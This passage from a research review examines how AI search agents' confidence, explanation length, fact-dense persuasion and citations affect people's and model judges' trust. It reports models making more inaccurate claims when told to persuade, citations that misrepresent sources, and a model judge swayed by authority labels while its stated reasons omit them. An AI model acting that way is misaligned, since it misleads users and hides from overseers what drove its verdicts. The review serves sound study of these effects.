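The failed searches show one way an agent could gather evidence without becoming more accurate. Some agents chose a plausible candidate before checking all the conditions, and then searched only for material about that candidate. One looked for a song by its lyrics before identifying the right television drama, and returned a song from a different drama. Oskamp suspected that his human judges were similarly attached to their first impressions. Most models also made more searches when they were wrong than when they were right, so a long search history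 is a poor reason to trust an answer. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.2 searches for wrong answers and 7.1 for right ones, probably in part because harder questions take more searches.

In a smaller comparison, people tried 60 of the questions, including 30 written by an AI, and had half an hour for each. They answered 9 correctly and 7 incorrectly and gave up on 44. GPT-5.5 gave up on 10. It answered 26 correctly, nearly three times as many as the people did, and 24 incorrectly, more than three times as many.

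GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5, two newer frontier models, were also overconfident when they searched Sánchez's full folder of documents. Both models also took a quiz on reading charts, which gave them the evidence directly, and were right 97% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence in the quiz was 98%, while Fable 5 was underconfident, with an average of 89%. The comparison shows that the same model can be overconfident in one task and underconfident in another, but it doesn't isolate the effect of searching because the quiz was also easier.

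### Confidence as a way to rank answers

Inflated confidence can still help an agent decide which answers to reconsider. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 on BrowseComp. At 90–94% stated confidence, the better of the two models was right only 53% of the time. But accuracy was close to zero when stated confidence was below 70%, and more than twice the overall average when it was above 95%.

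Ou and colleagues used this pattern to decide when an agent should try again. They used practice questions to choose a confidence threshold above which answers were clearly more accurate than average. If an agent's confidence fell below the threshold, the agent started over, up to ten attempts in all. In one version, the agent also saw its earlier low-confidence answers and had to give a different answer.

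| Method, gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp | Accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 |
| Most common answer from ten attempts | 47.5% | 10 |
| Retry from scratch when confidence is low | 52.1% | 3.8 |
| Retry and rule out earlier answers | 54.5% | 3.9 |

This method works if answers given with more confidence are generally more likely to be correct, even when the confidence figures are far too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found agents' confidence useful for ranking but too high to read as a probability. The drawback for anyone checking the result is that the agent retries until it is confident, so the errors that remain will tend to be confident ones.

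Later research shows that confidence becomes useful only near the end of a search. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on three sets of difficult research questions. The agents stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, it averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs eventually succeeded. AUC was about 0.60 at that point and 0.85 at the end.

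Average confidence had fallen to 65% by the end, and ECE had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. More importantly, final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of a run when the answer was right, and 6 points lower when it was wrong. Later evidence moved these agents' confidence in the right direction, whereas Xuan and colleagues found that confidence in wrong answers rose.

Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one, and the average was 8.5 per run. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 60% over three searches that each covered only some of the clues, and was 55% when it combined them in a fourth search. That search led it to Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 85% and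 then to 95% as it checked the details.

This suggests that searches can sometimes give negative feedback. A search for a simple fact usually returns a page with a plausible answer. But when a question sets several conditions, an agent can see that no page meets them all, much as a programmer can see that a test has failed. The difference between evidence tools and verification tools may therefore depend partly on the question. However, the two studies also used very different models, so a direct test would need to give the same model both kinds of question.

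### Search and forecasting

When a model forecasts an event, the answer may not be online yet, so a search can only find clues. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models predict the outcomes of 150 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Each model made forecasts at five points while betting was open, with and without search. The search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date, and the models never saw the betting price.

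The study compared each model's Brier score with that of the market price:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{model's Brier score}}{\text{market's Brier score}}$$

A positive score means the model beat the market, and −0.5 means its average squared error was 50% larger. Search improved the overall score of all ten models, by between 0.14 and 0.59, though none beat the market overall. The benefit depended heavily on the subject:

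| Subject | Average change with search | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Economic data | +0.96 | 10 of 10 |
| Sports | +0.39 | 10 of 10 |
| Science and technology | −0.03 | 4 of 10 |
| Politics | −0.08 | 3 of 10 |

In financial markets, search helped five models and hurt five. In politics, GPT-5.2's squared error was almost the same as the market's without search, but 48% larger with search.

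Brier scores alone do not show whether search made the political forecasts overconfident or pushed them in the wrong direction. The differences between subjects are also uncertain because each subject had only 30 questions and the study gives no margins of error.

More searching did not steadily improve the forecasts either. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall, scored −0.81 when it made one to three searches, 0.11 with four to seven, and −0.12 with 13 or more. The model chose how many searches to make, so it may have made more on harder questions. Assigning the number of searches at random would show whether extra searches made its forecasts worse.

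## Longer and denser explanations from AI

Users rarely see a model's own confidence, so they have to judge how likely its answer is to be right from the answer itself and any explanation that comes with it. A longer explanation helps them do this only if explanations for wrong answers look different from explanations for right ones.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people make this judgment. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. The researchers picked questions covering the full range of each model's internal confidence, so the models were right on only 50–63% of them. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

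The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Readers' estimates had AUCs of only 0.59–0.60, slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were also much less well calibrated than the models, mainly because they were overconfident. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than other readers.

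The explanations therefore left out much of what readers could have learned about the models' errors from the models' probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Second, a model that has already written its answer may continue with whatever text fits that answer best, so the explanation sounds confident even if the choice was close. The study did not test either idea.

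### Nine ways to explain the same answer

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated certainty with three lengths. Each explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words. For a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the shortest version was "I am sure that the answer is [A]", while the long version discussed velocity and the conservation of momentum.

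Readers' confidence closely followed the stated certainty. Short explanations also made readers more confident than no explanation, and long ones made them more confident still. The evidence was stronger for the effect of adding a short explanation than for the effect of lengthening it. The data were more than 100 times as likely if adding a short explanation had an effect as if it had none, compared with 25 times for lengthening it.

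The extra text did not help readers recognise errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so the answers were about equally accurate at every length. Longer explanations therefore raised average confidence without a matching rise in accuracy.

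Both AUCs were lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned statements of certainty, such as "I am sure," regardless of the model's confidence.

Length and content changed together in the experiment, so we can't tell whether readers responded to the number of words or to the additional reasons. Steyvers and colleagues cite research on peer review in which people found longer reviews more persuasive and informative than shorter ones containing the same information. Fluency could also influence readers, although long explanations aren't always easy to read.

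### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Readers respond to stated certainty, so a system could make that certainty informative by writing "I am not sure" when its internal confidence is low and "I am sure" when it is high. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a system from their existing responses by keeping only the trials in which the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" up to 65% confidence, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

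| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, readers of matched explanations | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| ECE, model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers of matched explanations | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

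Matching improved discrimination and calibration for all three models, and reduced the difference in AUC between model and reader by one-third to two-thirds. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same responses. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's explanations had an AUC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20, still better than with ordinary explanations. The participants had also seen many mismatched explanations, so people who used a system that always matched its wording might respond differently.

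Telling the models to sound sure or unsure sometimes changed more than their tone. When GPT-3.5 had to explain briefly why it was not sure of its correct answer to the question about the carts, it ended by naming a different answer as correct. In a third experiment, with 81 people, Steyvers and colleagues avoided some of this by having the models rewrite their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure. Matching worked about as well in that experiment.

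Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' confidence judgments, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to choose a better one. An overseer who can send doubtful answers to an expert would benefit more. The method also depends on the model's internal confidence, so when the model is confident in a wrong answer, readers will still see "I am sure."

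### Predicting what a model will do

An explanation could also help people understand how a model behaves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered version of the question. Some alterations replaced a key term, for example by asking whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it.

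Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Accuracy rose most, by 6 points, when the altered question added background facts. It fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the altered questions.

Confidence rose by more than a quarter of the scale's range, which is hard to justify given such a small gain in accuracy. The explanation always came in the second phase, so some of the rise may have come from considering a question for the second time, as with Oskamp's judges.

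The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it gave a condition they could apply to a new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a participant could apply the eligibility condition to a question about who is guaranteed lunch at school. Other explanations didn't address the condition that had changed, which left participants guessing. Some were convincing but irrelevant. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant decided that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, although the comparison didn't show how GPT-4 would answer.

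Explanations helped language models much more than they helped people. When Hong and Roth gave a similar task to two model judges, explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger judge's by about 15. A test with only model judges would have greatly overstated the benefit to people.

More explanation can raise confidence in wrong answers while also making confidence a better guide to accuracy. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which used GPT-4o as one of its judges, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 with the least information to 3.90 with a full written explanation. But confidence also tracked accuracy better with the full explanation, whereas with the least information, higher confidence went with lower accuracy.

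### Studies that found no rise in confidence

Explanations do not always make people more confident. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 people predict either whether a criminal defendant would reoffend or whether a person had a high income. One group saw only facts about the person, another also saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. After each of 50 decisions, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then learned whether they were right.

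Participants who saw the AI's prediction were slightly more confident than those without AI. Adding the explanation did not raise confidence further or significantly improve accuracy. These explanations were simple rules produced by software, which may be less persuasive than fluent prose. The feedback after each decision could also have kept participants from becoming overconfident, as it does for weather forecasters. Participants were in fact more accurate when they were more confident.

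*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations with 208 people who were deciding whether to rely on an AI's fact-checking verdicts. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Participants' average confidence in their own decisions was 5.70 out of 7 in the first group and 5.78 in the other two. All three groups could open the documents behind the verdict, and nearly everyone did, so the explanation was not their only evidence.

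*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that general information about how language models work did not significantly change how confident people were in their decisions about relying on a model for health questions. The effect on their trust in language models was significant in one statistical test but not in another. Such information gives no reason to believe any particular answer, so the study is a weak test of whether supporting arguments raise confidence.

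Differences in experimental design may explain part of the disagreement. Steyvers and colleagues showed each participant all nine styles, and Hong and Roth's participants made predictions both with and without explanations, so longer explanations stood out by contrast. Alufaisan and colleagues gave each person only one kind of explanation, as did Warren and colleagues. Photographs, too, made claims more believable only when people saw some claims with photographs and some without. If explanations work the same way, a chatbot that always writes long explanations would reassure its users less than Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest. Giving each reader explanations of only one length would test this.

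The studies also asked people different questions. Participants in the first two judged a model's answer or behaviour with little other information. Those in the later two rated their own decisions, and they had source documents or facts about the defendant to help them.

### Packing in facts

A long explanation may repeat a single point or make twenty separate claims. The largest source of evidence on the density of claims is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025). It reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade.

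The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions. Some described a persuasion technique, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values, while a basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction.

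Models were generally more persuasive under instructions that led them to make more checkable claims, with each additional claim associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. Some of this association may have other causes, because the number of claims was not randomly assigned and an instruction to use evidence could also change an argument's tone or structure.

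The instruction to use facts and evidence also made the most persuasive models less accurate. The researchers used a model with web search to rate each claim, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

| Model | Accurate claims, told to use facts and evidence | Accurate claims, other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
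| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would move opinion by about 16 points and make 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, models made about 6 claims, and 16% were inaccurate.

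False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, and it did not put participants off enough to cancel the persuasive effect of the extra claims.

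These experiments measured opinions on issues such as taxes and immigration, not confidence in answers that can be checked. Persuasion can even make people less sure of their views. Someone whose agreement with a policy rises from 10 to 25 out of 100 still opposes it, but less strongly. Participants who disagreed at the start moved the most, by about 15 points on average, compared with 9 for all participants, so many of the largest changes may have been reductions in certainty.

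The results therefore can't show that dense explanations make people overconfident about facts, though they make it plausible. An experiment could test this by attaching two, five or twenty supporting claims to right and wrong factual answers and asking readers for the probability that each answer is correct.

### When explanations help readers find errors

An explanation can make a reader more willing to accept an answer and also better at judging it. To distinguish these effects, researchers have to analyze right and wrong answers separately. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and other online participants made decisions about tutoring with advice from an AI. Written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text did not. When the AI gave only its verdict, the tutors were less prone to follow wrong advice than the other participants. With written reasoning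 alone, the two groups' error rates on wrong advice were 75% and 80%, which no longer differed significantly.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction accepted 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. Showing the AI's probabilities instead of explanations did not improve overall accuracy.

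The most likely reason for the difference is that LSAT questions contain the information needed to answer them. A reader can check each step of an explanation against the question and notice if one doesn't follow. A decision about tutoring depends more on judgment, so plausible reasoning is harder to refute.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately made checking difficult. They recruited 125 people with a high-school education to judge answers from DeepSeek-R1 to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The published results imply the following rates:

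| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning and the one-sided explanations persuaded readers without informing them. Their figures only partly support this, because both kinds of text raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. But neither made readers better at rejecting wrong answers, while showing them arguments for and against did. Each group had only 25 people, who judged four right and four wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

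The benefit also depended on what readers already knew. The model's reasoning, or a summary of it, helped most when readers were familiar with a problem, and arguments on both sides helped most when they doubted they could solve it themselves. This fits the explanation for the LSAT result, because a reader who can't check an argument can still learn from an opposing one that the answer is open to doubt.

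These results also show why an explanation that reads well may not be useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats as separate questions whether an explanation seems sensible to readers, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, and whether it helps people make better decisions. More detail can make an explanation seem more sensible without improving it in the other two ways.

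Readers can miss an error even when the explanation contains everything they need to find it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers changed the conclusion so that it no longer matched the reasoning. Participants caught an estimated 25% of these errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

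This suggests that a medium length may be best, but the evidence is weak. The seven altered answers were divided among three lengths, an average of two or three per length, and some questions may have been harder than others. The longest answer was also only 150 words. The low detection rates are more informative than the differences between them. Even at the best length, participants missed nearly half of the conclusions that contradicted the reasoning just above them.

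## Citations attached to AI answers

Unlike an explanation, which gives readers reasons they can weigh for themselves, a citation points to someone else who has apparently said the same thing. Readers can open the source and check, or take the citation as a sign that the answer is reliable and read on.

### The influence of a named source

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles and varied only the named source. They told some students that an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible came from Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led work on the atomic bomb, and told others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23% of students moved towards an article's view when its source was credible, compared with about 7% when it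 was not. Both groups learned the facts about equally well.

The difference had disappeared four weeks later. Students seemed to remember the arguments but no longer connect them with the source.

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman gave students arguments for a new final exam. Students who thought they might have to take it responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it would start ten years later responded mainly to the expertise of the source. By the same logic, citations should have the most influence on users who are in a hurry or know little about the subject.

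Giving weight to an expert source is often sensible. But an AI system chooses its own citations, and the cited page may not support the system's claim.

### Real and random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut each one to three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10.

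The researchers randomly showed each participant zero, one or five citations. They found the citations by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer, so the chatbot had not used them to write it. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 saw random ones taken from other participants' questions.

| Citations per answer | Average trust (1–10) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
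| Five | 8.17 |

Participants trusted answers with one or five citations significantly more than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13.

We can't tell from these results whether people trusted the answers too much, because a trust rating is not a probability and the researchers did not grade the answers. But participants were randomly shown answers with or without citations, so both groups of answers should have been about equally accurate. A search can usually find related pages even for a wrong answer, so the links gave participants little reason to trust an answer more unless they looked at the pages.

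The study compared people who saw different numbers of citations. Citations, unlike photographs, may therefore have an effect even when every answer has them, as in many AI search tools.

The evidence on random citations is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. A rise of 0.13 points could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. The only direct comparison with uncited answers was limited to answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for uncited answers.

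It is also unclear why random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. Participants saw only a bracketed number unless they moved the mouse over it to reveal the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.77%, so they usually could not have known that a citation was random. For the checked answers alone to cause the 0.27-point gap, their ratings would have had to fall by nearly 3 points, but they were less than a point below the average for cited answers. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between the people in the two groups. Each person also gave about ten of the 3,040 ratings, but the statistical tests treated all the ratings as independent, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

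### Who checks the sources

Participants trusted answers less when they had checked a citation. Ding and colleagues interpret this using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, people check citations because they already doubt the answer.

The correlation can't show whether checking lowers trust, because participants chose when to check. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or come to doubt it after seeing an unfamiliar web address. A strange or difficult question could also have caused both the doubt and the checking. Men, liberals and people in cities checked more often, as did people shown more citations: 58% of those shown five checked at least once, compared with 25% of those shown one. Some of that difference may be accidental, since a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five citation numbers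 than over a single one.

After people checked a random citation, their trust in later answers did not significantly change, which counts against the idea that checking exposed the chatbot as unreliable. A better experiment would ask randomly chosen participants to open the sources, then compare how well they and the other participants could tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Broken and irrelevant links

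Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, which they preregistered by publishing their analysis plan in advance. They recruited 4,927 American adults, broadly matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants read Google's AI search answers to nine queries, on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, and rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

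The experiment included a modern version of Hovland and Weiss's test. Some participants saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result and learned that AI had not written it. They trusted it slightly more, by 0.04 points, but the difference did not hold up in a stricter statistical test.

Reference links had a larger effect, raising trust by 0.09 points compared with the same AI answers without links. That is only about 1.5% of the scale's range, and the effect on trust was significant for three of the nine queries. Links also made people more willing to share the answers.

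Li and Aral tested bad references by replacing one link in some answers. The new link was broken in five of the queries and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not significant. A bad link made no significant difference even in the first answer, which participants spent the most time on.

In Li and Aral's experiment, people did not trust an answer noticeably less when one of its links was invented, irrelevant or broken and the rest were valid. Li and Aral conclude more broadly that references increase trust even when they are invented, irrelevant or broken, but people might react differently to an answer whose links were all bad. The estimate for irrelevant links is also too imprecise to rule out a loss of trust as large as the entire gain from having references.

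More worryingly, Google's answer to the query about inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Anyone who read the title could have noticed the mistake. Yet this was one of the three queries for which references significantly raised trust.

### How often citations support the claims

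This matters more if bad citations are common. Two of the nine answers Li and Aral collected in January 2024 misrepresented their sources or answered the wrong question, before the researchers changed anything.

Larger audits have found similar problems. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang (2023) had people check answers from four AI search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The figures differ because a sentence can have no citation, or one that supports only part of it. Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, so readers could not judge the citations by the quality of the writing.

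Two audits from 2025 tested later systems. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of the individual medical statements made by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from its sources. Nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported that journalists had found serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, in 31% of AI answers to questions about the news.

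The figures are not directly comparable, because an answer with ten statements has ten chances to contain an error. They also measure whether citations support the claims, not whether the claims are true. These can differ because a true claim can have a useless citation, or the cited source can itself be wrong.

### How people vote on answers with citations

Preference votes provide much more data than these experiments, though they measure confidence less directly. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website where users asked two anonymous AI search systems their own questions and voted for the better answer. In seven weeks, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from people in 136 countries.

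They analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI system a strength and predicts the winner from the difference. Adding a feature such as the number of citations gives:

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here *s* is the strength of each system, *z* is answer A's scaled advantage over answer B on the feature, and *γ* is the feature's coefficient. If the systems are equally strong, each answer has a 50% chance of winning when *γ* is zero. When *γ* is 0.27, an advantage of one unit raises A's chance to 57%.

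Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ran a similar website for questions about scientific research and repeated much of the analysis. The main coefficients were:

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15 (with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | (included above) |
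| Length of answer | 0.33 | 0.14 |

In Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones, but in SciArena, citations that failed to support the answer counted against it. The directions of these effects are easier to compare than their sizes, because the two websites' data may have been on different scales.

The Search Arena result is based on only about 800 conversations, fewer than the number of votes, because reading the cited pages was expensive. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to decide whether each page supported the claim. It labelled some citations "irrelevant" when the page covered a related subject or the claim went only slightly beyond the source. A voter could reasonably find such a link useful.

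The results are also correlations. Answers that cover more of a topic tend to make more claims and have more citations of every kind, so voters may have liked the coverage rather than the citations. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact, and many asked for advice or analysis, so votes often weren't judgments of correctness.

Voters tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and to reject those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the rejected answers and suggest that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or too old if it was about current events. Users may therefore care less about a source's general reputation than about whether it seems to fit the question.

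### Why researchers voted differently

Expertise is the most obvious explanation for the difference between the two websites. SciArena's initial votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training in judging the answers. When a second expert judged the same pair of answers, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. In a small check of Search Arena votes, experts agreed with users 68% of the time, though the experts didn't know what the users had wanted from their questions.

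The design of SciArena also made citations easier to judge. Both AI systems received the same 30 extracts from scientific papers, so neither could win by finding better material. The website removed bold type and bullet points, which can influence voters. Citations appeared as names and years rather than numbered links, so a researcher in the field might recognise the papers. SciArena's negative coefficient may come partly from contradictions, because it counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together.

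These differences all occurred together, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. Giving the same answers to researchers and to ordinary users would isolate the effect of expertise.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separated the number of citations in an answer from their diversity. Four citations to different papers are more diverse than four citations to the same paper. They analysed 12,249 SciArena votes and 169 expert comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA, and accounted for the length and content of the answers. The table shows how a typical (one standard deviation) increase in each feature changed an answer's chance of winning.

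| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More mismatches between text and reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |

Experts therefore preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. This seems to conflict with the small positive coefficient for number of citations that Zhao and colleagues found in SciArena, probably because citing a new paper raises both the number and the diversity. When the analysis holds diversity constant, extra citations mostly repeat sources already cited, adding clutter but no new support. The experts seem to have treated repeated citations as adding little evidence, much as a careful reader should treat a web page copied from another.

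### Model judges and fake authority

Developers often replace human voters with model judges, which are faster and cheaper. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fake citations could change the judges' verdicts. Six models compared pairs of answers, then compared them again after another model had added an invented citation to one answer. The researchers also repeated the comparison with the answers unchanged, because a judge's verdict can vary between attempts.

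| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict with a fake citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |

The fake citation made a large difference to ChatGPT's verdicts and almost none to GPT-4-Turbo's. Invented books and quotations had more influence than invented web links. All these models are now old. The paired answers in the dataset were also often similar in quality, so a small influence could change the verdict.

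Fake authority is easy to add to an answer. For its test material, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) used an open model to add one or two invented studies and some academic phrases to wrong answers without changing their claims. The model also rewrote the correct answers in a casual, hesitant style. This makes the test harder, but it means that a judge's mistakes can't be attributed to the citations alone.

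A label can influence an AI judge even without a citation. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when labels attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Labels dating an answer to 2025 or 1950 had a larger effect, shifting its choices by 30 points.

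Like Hovland and Weiss's students, a judge could have a good reason to favour an expert, since a reliable label would be evidence about the answer. But GPT-4o had no way to verify the label, and its written reasons listed strengths such as clarity and completeness, never the label. An overseer who read those reasons would not have learned that the label had influenced the verdict. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, describe a judge that gave a fake citation as a reason for its choice, so some cases are easier to catch than others.

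Citations can also affect a model's own answers. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on 220,564 prompts that combined true or false claims with real or fabricated citations. Real and fabricated citations both increased hallucinations (false or invented output) compared with no citation. Fabricated citations attached to true claims had the largest effect, raising the rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. The prestige of the cited journal or conference hardly mattered, so the models seem to have responded more to the presence of a citation than to its apparent quality.

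Hou and colleagues found that four open model judges detected some citation faults and missed others. Experts had penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list, but the judges did not do so significantly. The judges favoured an answer less when the researchers scrambled the titles in its reference list or changed the years. Swapping the links so that each title had the wrong one changed their preferences by only 2 to 4 points. Unlike human voters, the judges could not open the sources, so they could not check where a link led.

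Changing a citation's year to an incorrect past year hurt an answer more than changing it to a future year, even though a paper from the future can't exist. This may be because the judges preferred citations that looked recent, as GPT-4o did with answers labelled 2025, and didn't check whether the dates made sense.

### How votes could teach models to add citations

Developers also use preference votes to train models. They first train a reward model, a network that gives higher scores to the answers people preferred. The reward model often uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score for each answer in place of a strength for each AI system. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

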